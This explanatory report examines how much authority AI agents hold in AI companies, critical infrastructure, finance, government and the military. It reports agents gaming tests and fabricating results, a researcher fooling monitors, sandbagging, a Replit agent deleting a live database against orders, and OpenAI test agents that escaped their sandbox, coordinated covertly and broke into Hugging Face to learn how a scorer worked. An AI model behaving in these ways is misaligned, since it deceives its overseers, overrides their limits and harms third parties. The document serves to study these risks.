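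OpenAI knew about Sol's behaviour. Its system card (the safety document published with a model) mentioned the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", R&D World reported. METR published its findings on 26 June, and the model became publicly available on 9 July, according to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*. METR assessed the danger mostly by what Sol was able to do. It judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, and thought limited capability was still the more important protection against a catastrophic loss of control.

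Customers largely decide how much access a publicly available model gets. Coding agents can often read and change a company's files and run programs, and Anthropic's usage data showed that they often do so without asking permission. AI companies also use such agents for much of their own engineering. A tendency to cheat on hard tasks hasn't kept models out of this work.

One reason may be that companies have no alternative that doesn't cheat. In the made-up example, 80 percent of the candidates were sound, so a buyer could reject the rest and still have most of them to choose from. In practice, nearly every coding model that Gui tested looked for the answers. A firm that refused to use any model that ever cheats might therefore have to do without AI agents, while its competitors used them and put up with some cheating.

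Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the filter is working as intended here. Programmers can review code, run it and undo most mistakes, so coding is one of the less critical jobs where a system's faults ought to show up. The filter would fail if someone saw those faults and still gave the system control of a power grid, and Sol's release isn't an example of that. The reply is fair, but making it means giving up part of the original argument. In the paperclip example, misbehaviour led to an immediate shutdown, whereas a coding agent that cheats usually stays in use. The argument then depends on organisations refusing to give more critical jobs to a system they already find useful.

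### Monitoring, inspection and withdrawal

Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem to address during development and for as long as the system is in use, rather than only through tests before deployment. They also think defenders have advantages over a deceptive system, such as being able to examine its internals and surround it with several layers of defence.

Monitoring gives defenders many chances to catch the same system. If a monitor has a 10 percent chance of noticing each gamed action, and the chances are independent, the probability that 30 such actions all go unnoticed is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4 percent. Even a poor monitor is therefore likely to catch a system that cheats often. It is much less useful against a system that rarely cheats or whose usual trick it can't detect.

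METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One of its researchers spent some weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. It concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat, because the models need to write out their reasoning to do anything this difficult. This is reassuring as long as models write out their reasoning honestly, and the Google run is a reason not to assume that they will.

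METR also took some comfort from how openly Sol cheated. It argued that if OpenAI could detect this behaviour and was willing to report it, OpenAI would probably detect more worrying tendencies too. OpenAI had to approve the evaluation before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions. But METR's argument makes good results hard to interpret. METR said it might be more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

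In one small example, Apollo Research found that Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than the earlier GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol might have been worse at recognising tests, or it might have recognised them without saying so. METR saw a lot of reasoning about the evaluation environment, which makes it somewhat less likely that Sol was worse at recognising tests.

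Looking inside the model could help settle such cases. In principle this is the best way to lower $q$, because a model that has learned not to report its cheating may still show signs of it internally. Narayanan and Kapoor say the value of this advantage depends on how developers build the system and how much they invest in the research. They admit, in discussing the sepsis tool, that methods for inspecting models can't yet catch such errors reliably. Their reply is promising, but it still depends mostly on future research.

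The remaining question is whether a system is withdrawn after it fails. Hospitals did turn off the sepsis tool, and Epic replaced it. The AI Futures Project gives a less encouraging example from July 2025, when the social media site X released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. The failure was noticed and highly public, but X took the chatbot down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

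A system also has to be withdrawn before it does great harm. Withdrawal works well if the first serious failure does little damage, as with a robot caught shoplifting, but it doesn't help if the system behaves well in every minor job and first fails badly in a control room. Even testing can give a system an opportunity to do harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

The filter also depends on someone having to decide whether a system deserves more trust. A regulator usually requires that decision for a new medical device, but nobody has to make it when an email assistant moves from newsletters to customer contracts, and the only evidence anyone looks at may be that the newsletters went well.

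## How far AI has been let into critical infrastructure and regulated sectors

Power companies, banks and hospitals are the places most likely to require a formal decision about whether an AI system deserves more trust. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these sectors act as gatekeepers, AI should be common there in minor jobs and rare in jobs where a mistake would do great harm. The usual adoption figures can't test this because they count a company as using AI whether the software drafts letters or disconnects power lines.

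### Four degrees of authority

It helps to sort uses of AI by what the system can do before a person steps in:

1. The system advises. For example, it forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand, and engineers decide what to do about it.
2. The system acts after approval. It prepares a plan for rerouting power and carries it out once an engineer agrees.
3. The system acts alone within fixed limits. A protective relay disconnects a line when the current passes a set level, and it can't do anything else.
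4. The system acts alone without such limits. An agent with full control of the control-room software could change any setting, including the ones meant to restrain it.

Safety limits don't constrain a system that can change them. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent at an electricity company that seems to work within safety thresholds but can loosen them, so in practice it acts without limits. Requiring human approval can also provide little protection, as with the Claude Code users who accepted nearly every request.

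Relays acted without human approval long before modern AI, and grids also have automatic controls that adjust the output of power stations every few seconds. Each of these devices does one job by a rule that engineers can write down, so they have a good idea of how it can fail. A general-purpose agent with the same degree of authority has many more actions open to it, because it can attempt almost anything its connections allow. News that a utility has automated something is therefore weak evidence that it has given authority to such an agent.

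### Electricity and water

On 3 December 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Load-Bearing*, a study of AI in US critical infrastructure. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that these sectors increasingly rely on AI for their core operations, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. They emphasise its use in managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They write that a faulty model at a bank might send someone an unneeded fraud alert, but if an AI-enabled control system fails at a utility, "the power might go out and pipes run dry".

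Pendleton and colleagues compare the adoption of AI in critical infrastructure with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards now, before AI is so deeply built in that changing course costs too much. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene. A system could then gain authority without any change to its permissions. For example, if nobody on a shift can forecast without a particular tool, that tool more or less determines their decisions, even if its official role is only to advise.

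AI can be essential to managing a grid either as a forecast that every operator relies on or as a controller that acts alone. Most of the specific uses that utilities and officials describe are closer to the forecast, with the system mainly advising. Adoption may therefore be less far ahead of the normal technology view's predictions than it sounds. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists load and weather forecasting and managing trees near power lines. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections and mapping, and to spot equipment problems early.

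Two other items on Utility Dive's list, demand response and aggregation, may go further by letting software switch equipment by itself within limits. Demand response gets customers to use less power at busy times, and aggregation coordinates many small sources such as home batteries.

The US Energy Department's projects also mostly involve advice. Its officials say AI is helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another (Federal News Network, *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026). The department is also funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, 2026). Such a tool may only advise, but an operator with thirty seconds to decide has little chance to question the advice. Planning uses, such as deciding which substations to upgrade,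 leave more time for checking. FAS's *Unlocking AI’s Grid Modernization Potential* (2024) lists these as things AI could do for the grid, which isn't evidence that anyone has adopted it for them.

Better official evidence should come from New York. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list, within 60 days, all the AI systems in their operations. They must then report twice a year and say whether each system uses generative AI or classical machine learning (older methods, usually trained for one task), according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The commission's definition of AI covers predictions, recommendations and decisions, so the lists should include both forecasting systems and controllers.

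The order is some evidence against the gatekeeping claim. Utilities are among the most heavily regulated companies, yet their regulator had to ask what AI they were already using, so it presumably hadn't approved each use in advance. But none of the uses that Utility Dive reports from the commission or Consolidated Edison puts a general-purpose agent in charge of switching the power. There is much less public evidence about water. The order applies to water companies, but Utility Dive's examples come from electricity.

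Governments also encourage adoption. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed infrastructure providers to build AI into their daily operations, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (2026), Robert Lee warns that industrial firms are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor it. Lee has a commercial reason to say so, because he runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, but Pendleton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Meanwhile, AI is getting better at attacking power and water systems, as Sabin reported in October 2026.

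### Five years to test a mammogram reader

Medicine has a much clearer example of a gate that works. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI support. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

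This product only advises on whether a woman has cancer, but it decides on its own how many radiologists read her scan. The trial's designers required at least one radiologist to read every scan, however confident the software was.

In an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per thousand women and screening without it found 5.1, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but there was no sign that detection had fallen.

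Cancers that screening misses show up later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. Under the trial's rule, AI support would count as no worse if the data ruled out an increase of more than 20 percent. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support narrowly met that standard.

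Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women. AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

The trial began enrolling in April 2021, and its interval cancer results came out in January 2026. Better software couldn't have shortened the wait much, because the researchers had to see who developed cancer. In the meantime the software changed. *Performance across different versions* compares version 1.7, which the trial used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers there was almost no difference. The update looks like an improvement, but the trial itself didn't test it.

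This is much like the gatekeeping Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It suits a product that does one job and whose failures doctors can count. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer may replace it within months, so a five-year trial of each version would be unworkable.

Some screening programmes have a simpler check on AI. Germany's requires two independent radiologists to interpret the scans, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Under such a rule, software can advise the radiologists but can't send a scan to just one of them, however well it performed in Sweden. Medicine doesn't always have either kind of check, as Epic's sepsis tool showed.

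### Finance by degree of authority

The best official figures on finance come from a survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Three quarters of the firms surveyed were already using AI, but foundation models, the large general-purpose kind behind chatbots, made up only 17 percent of the uses.

The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 55 percent of uses in the survey involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24 percent (about 13 percent of all uses) were semi-autonomous, meaning the system made a range of decisions itself but needed human oversight for critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2 percent of all uses were fully autonomous, and most of the models did work of low importance.

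The semi-autonomous systems mostly act alone within limits, but wait for approval in difficult cases. It is less clear how much freedom the "fully autonomous" systems have. A program whose only power is to refuse card payments over £50 without asking anyone is fully autonomous in one sense, but tightly limited. The 2 percent could include systems like this as well as systems with hardly any limits.

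These figures are also two years old. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* says a new survey is under way. In April 2026, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* from CCAF, a research centre at Cambridge, described the industry as moving quickly from classical machine learning to generative AI and increasingly autonomous agents.

In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93 percent of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. This implies that about 58 percent of firms had agents with some autonomy, compared with 2 percent of uses in the official survey. Part of the gap may be real growth since 2024, but the industry survey also counts firms, while the official one counts uses. A bank with 200 uses of AI, one of which sorts incoming post unattended, would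 count in full in the industry survey even though that use is only 0.5 percent of its total. The industry figure is therefore evidence that agents have spread, but it reveals very little about what they are allowed to decide.

### Trading limits before and after the crash

Trading programs were acting without human approval of each trade long before the current interest in AI agents. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes and then largely recovered. According to a joint report published that September by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a large investor had used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

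The selling program used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. As prices fell, high-speed trading programs began passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding real buyers. The selling program acted alone, but its pace was limited to $0.09V$, where $V$ is volume, so the other programs could triple that limit by tripling $V$. It didn't look for a loophole, so this isn't proxy exploitation, but it does show how a bad proxy can cause trouble well beyond its owner's own trades when nobody approves each step.

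An existing circuit breaker on the futures exchange helped stop the fall by pausing trading in the contract for five seconds, after which prices steadied. Individual shares had no equivalent, and some traded for a penny and others for $100,000. In June regulators approved circuit breakers for large companies' shares that paused trading for five minutes if a price moved by 10 percent within five minutes.

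Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites circuit breakers as a control, but the ones for individual shares were introduced a month after the harm. The breaker already in place worked without anyone needing to know what the selling program was for. It belonged to the exchange, so no trader's software could change its settings. Exchanges could also cancel the most absurd trades afterwards.

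### Later dates and narrower rules

Narayanan and Kapoor listed the European Union's AI Act and the US regulation of medical devices among the rules that slow down risky uses of AI. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for a list of sensitive uses, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

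The Act's requirements still exist, and older laws on medical devices and electricity continue to apply. But the postponement gives companies another 16 months to deploy AI in water or power systems before the postponed duties begin. Forecasts that rely on regulation to slow adoption have to allow for legislators changing the timetable.

In April 2026, three US bank regulators revised their model risk guidance, which explains how banks should test and monitor the models they use for things like credit decisions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) leaves generative and agentic AI out of its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a decades-old kind of credit model but not an AI agent, contrary to the gatekeeping view that novelty ought to bring more scrutiny.

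The guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it. The OCC also withdrew several older documents, including its main 2011 guidance on model risk and a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring.

Banks still have to apply their general risk management to AI agents, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, and the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In Britain, a 2026 review for the Financial Conduct Authority recommended adapting the boundary of what the authority regulates and monitoring the move to autonomous models, according to Family Wealth Report. Regulators evidently know there is a gap, but AI agents are already in use in both countries while the regulators work out how to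 fill it.

### Agents that arrive with the office software

Sector rules usually apply to products with a stated purpose, such as detecting cancer or protecting a power line. A general-purpose agent may come with email or programming software whose stated purpose is office work. A hospital that would spend years evaluating a diagnostic device may get an AI assistant through a routine software update.

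Suppose the electricity company in Marklund and colleagues' example buys its coding agent as a programming tool. The EU's definition counts a system in this sector as high-risk if its maker intends it to be a safety component. A general coding tool isn't obviously one, even if it edits the code that sets the safety thresholds. New York's broader definition covers any machine-based system whose decisions influence "real or virtual environments", so the company would probably have to list the agent.

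The agent would be harder to catch if a supplier used it and sent the electricity company finished updates. The company might never learn that AI had written them, and then it couldn't list the agent among the AI systems it relies on. The Bank of England survey found that a third of the AI uses that finance firms knew about came from third parties.

Some older rules would apply whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Mandatory reliability standards in North America require grid operators to authorise and document changes to important computer systems, and to test changes to the most critical ones first. These checks suit general-purpose agents better than product-by-product approval does, because they control what reaches the grid rather than which software people use at work. They still depend on a reviewer spotting one loosened threshold in a long update, and on tests that the agent can't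 edit.

### What adoption figures can show

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that measures of adoption should account for how intensively people use AI, whether it replaces or assists them, and how much is at stake. This would be much better than just counting the firms that use AI, but an average can still be misleading about reach, which depends mostly on the few systems with the most power.

A bank might have 100 uses of AI, two of them fully autonomous, and a year later have 300, four of them fully autonomous. The autonomous share would have fallen from 2 percent to about 1.3 percent, although the number of autonomous systems had doubled. If one of the new systems could move customers' money, the bank would have given AI far more reach, even though someone looking only at the share might think it had become more cautious.

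Counts of uses also don't show what the systems have in common. Ten banks that each use an AI model to approve loans count as ten uses, but if they all rent the same model, one fault could affect all ten. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of a global survey, mentions a related worry that as decisions become more automated, errors become harder to detect and may spread.

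The low share of autonomous uses in the UK survey is therefore decent evidence about what a typical financial firm did in 2024, but weak evidence about the riskiest firm or about 2026. No comparable official figure exists yet for electricity or water. New York's inventories could help, especially if they record what each system can change without human approval, who supplied it, and whether it can change its own limits.

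## How much authority AI agents have in AI companies, government and armed forces

The AI Futures Project rests most of its case on AI companies, governments and armed forces because it thinks the boldest adopters set the pace. An AI company usually needs nobody's approval to let an agent edit its own training code, whereas a utility that connects an AI system to its grid answers to a regulator. Armed forces keep much of their use of AI secret. The project's case supports the reach premise only if these adopters give AI systems real authority, and if that authority extends far enough outside their own organizations to make up for slow hospitals and cautious grid operators.

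### What an agent can touch inside an AI company

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that researchers at the company were also heavily using "Model 2", an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, to write software and automate engineering work.

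An agent that writes code for an AI company can affect its products and internal tools. If the agent can also start jobs on the computing cluster that trains and runs the company's models, it can use up a lot of expensive computing time. Access to training runs has the most effect on later systems, because reinforcement learning relies on code that scores a model's attempts. An agent that loosened the scoring to make its own work look successful would also change what the next model learns to do. The damage could end up in a model that millions of people use, whereas in most firms a gamed objective spoils the firm's own work.

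Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports the company's warning that each version of Claude might soon build the next with no people involved. That hasn't happened yet. METR found in autumn 2026 that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

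Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several limits on internal use of its models, including reviews of code changes, sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), classifiers that block some actions, and monitoring. Anthropic also judges that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through Anthropic's own use.

One danger it considers is "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does worse work than it could across many tasks. Sandboxes offer little protection against this, because the model needs no extra permissions to do its assigned work badly in ways that reviewers don't notice.

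### METR's estimate of the speed-up

If agents do a lot of useful research inside an AI company, its models should improve faster. METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to check whether this was happening, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

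*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

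When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of unreleased models rule out steady progress with a single jump at the Mythos model, which is how the public models alone could be read.

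METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

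The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public account was less worrying than its private one. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

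### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

A model's capabilities depend on how much computing goes into training it and on how efficiently the training methods use that computing. Let $g_C$ be the growth rate of training compute and $g_A$ the growth rate of that efficiency, so that overall progress is $g_C+g_A$. If overall progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, efficiency has to grow at

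$$g_A' = 2(g_C+g_A)-g_C = g_C+2g_A,$$

which is $2+g_C/g_A$ times its old rate. If compute and efficiency used to contribute equally, efficiency now has to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the rate of discovery is proportional to $\sqrt{LK}$, where $L$ is research labour and $K is the computing power available for experiments. With $K$ unchanged, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on a factor of about ten, which is very uncertain. Anthropic staff have informally reported about twelve.

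The result depends heavily on using a square root, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. With an exponent of 0.7, tripling the rate of discovery would take about 4.8 times as much labour, and with 0.3 it would take 39 times as much. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good as before, Kwa estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree.

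These figures don't measure authority. An AI assistant could make a researcher ten times as productive and still need approval for every training run. But a researcher who directs ten times as much work in a day has about a tenth as long to check each piece.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

The translation of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, is one example of this kind of supervision. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year. One engineer and up to 64 copies of Claude finished it in eleven days, for around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

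Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. At its fastest, the system produced about 1,300 lines a minute.

Nobody could have read all of this code as it was written. At one line per second, without stopping, reading the million lines the project added would take nearly twelve days. Sumner read a lot of the code, but mostly watched the process and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong.

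The most independent check was Bun's existing test suite, which contained more than a million individual checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. Sumner made sure the tests were really running before he merged the new code. Even so, 19 known faults got through, and the team has since fixed them all.

Claude Code has included the new version of Bun since 17 June, about five weeks after the merge. Willison (2026), a programmer, found evidence of this in an installed copy of Claude Code. Code that AI agents had written and no person had read in full was therefore running on many other people's computers, and no sector regulator had to approve it.

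The agents had a lot of autonomy, but they didn't control those computers. To do harm through Bun, they would have had to get something dangerous past the reviewers, the tests and Sumner. The reviewers were copies of the same model and might have shared its blind spots, so the older tests were especially valuable.

### Damage within an agent's permissions

About two minutes into the full translation, the agents started interfering with one another. One ran a command that sets aside unfinished work, and another ran one that discards uncommitted changes. These were simply mistakes, since losing the work didn't help any agent score better. Sumner told them to stop using those commands.

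A later problem was a small case of proxy exploitation. Sumner asked Claude to get all the parts of the program to compile (turn into something a computer can run). Claude replaced functions that had errors with stand-ins, which reduced the number of errors without making the program work. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

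In a better-known case, in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives. Lemkin recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically keep live databases separate from development databases. The deletion also looks like plain error, because it brought the agent no closer to finishing its task.

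Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic says the effects were minimal. It withholds details to protect the organisations involved, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude misunderstood its task or was trying too hard to complete it.

Whether the cause was a plain error or proxy exploitation makes little difference to the database's owner, but it matters more for the argument from gamed objectives. People have a reason to investigate plain errors, which usually make an agent's results look worse. Proxy exploitation tends to make the results look better, so it can continue for as long as people judge the agent by them.

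### Officials who take advice

Evidence about government is much thinner. The survey that the AI Futures Project cites, from 2025 or earlier, measures how often government employees use AI, not what they use it for. It would count an official who shortens letters with a chatbot every morning as a frequent user, but not one who asks it once which countries to sanction.

Drafting a rule can bring some influence, because whoever writes the first version often decides what everyone else argues about. Making a recommendation brings more, especially if the official receiving it has little time or expertise. But in both cases someone with legal authority still has to act. The group's strongest example is the tariff formula that a chatbot may have supplied. If it did, the government adopted a chatbot's recommendation.

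The group also expects a feedback loop in which AI influences the regulation of AI. It suggests that AI companies with superintelligent systems could use them to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. This prediction concerns systems far more persuasive than a drafting assistant, so a survey of current office use provides little support for it.

An official who takes advice from an AI still holds the power to decide. A minister can ignore a chatbot, ask someone else, or reverse a decision that goes badly, and courts and legislatures can intervene. How much protection this gives depends on how often officials reject bad advice. The share of all recommendations they accept doesn't measure that, since most of the recommendations may be good. A better test would slip in some obviously bad advice, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands for its Claude Code testers.

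If many government departments consult the same chatbot, they may all make the same mistake at the same time, as could banks that rent the same model. This could happen even though each department is free to reject the chatbot's advice.

### Human control of weapons

The AI Futures Project says it doesn't know all the details of how armed forces use AI, but some military uses are public. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that AI had helped to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked its output. On the scale of four degrees of authority, such a system only advises, though it advises on whom to attack.

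A 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgment by choosing where and when to switch on a weapon that then selects its own targets, so the directive doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each strike.

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its account of the talks, but the affirmation wasn't a treaty and didn't cover other weapons.

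For those other weapons, human control could mean that a person chooses the target, approves one that a machine has chosen, or watches with the power to stop an attack. Approval adds little control if the person has only seconds to decide.

### Whether these adopters are enough

The evidence that people delegate work to AI is strongest for AI companies, but those companies don't run power stations or command missiles. Governments and armed forces do have power on that scale, and a state with a large nuclear arsenal already has enough reach to threaten civilisation. However, the evidence on how they use AI mostly describes systems that give advice, or systems whose authority is unknown. So the evidence doesn't show that use by AI companies, governments and armed forces alone gives AI dangerous reach, though military secrecy means outsiders can't rule it out.

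AI companies could still have a large indirect effect on other organisations. Their agents' work can reach many of these organisations through software updates, as happened with Bun, and a flaw introduced in training could affect every customer of the resulting model at once. But customers would decide what that model could control, unless it broke into their systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of the delay comes after invention. Faster research doesn't refute this, but it gives slow institutions less time to prepare. If AI keeps improving at twice its earlier rate, then during the five years a regulator takes to test a safeguard, AI will make as much progress as it used to make in ten.

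AI companies can also restrict their own agents, and have good reason to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made after its models got into real computer systems during tests. The company blames the incidents partly on poor operational security and partly on the models' willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". A company that owns the computers its agents run on can cut off internet access or block dangerous commands without waiting for anyone else.

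Many such restrictions barely reduce an agent's usefulness. Replit's agent didn't need the power to delete a live database, and Sumner's agents could translate code without commands that discarded one another's work. It is harder to restrict an agent whose job is to improve the training of the next model, because least privilege allows an agent whatever access its task requires, and this task requires access to the training code. The company can still make someone else approve the changes, but that person has to understand them, and has less time for each one as the research speeds up.

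## Whether AI agents can gain access nobody gave them

A restriction limits an AI agent's reach only if the agent can't get past it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing tried to cheat on a test. In the process, they escaped from an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. This is the best-documented case so far of agents gaining access nobody gave them.

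### An impossible test

The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. An agent gets a program with a specified weakness and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline. It launched tens of thousands of them starting on 7 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

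Many of the tasks had no solution, because the specified weakness didn't actually let anyone reach the flag. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Task for task, an unsolved problem was therefore about

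$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents with a legitimate way to succeed mostly stayed out of it.

The stuck agents began using a shared internal service as a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face.

### Finding out how the test was marked

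METR found that the agents mostly had the answers already. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check whether they had used the intended weakness. They needed to fool that scorer, and they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how it worked.

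OpenAI calls reward hacking a primary driver of the incident, alongside persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. Its post illustrates reward hacking with the CoastRunners boat, but these agents could take far more actions than the boat could, and more than OpenAI realised. When they tried to exploit the score, they accessed another company's computers because they expected to find information about the score there.

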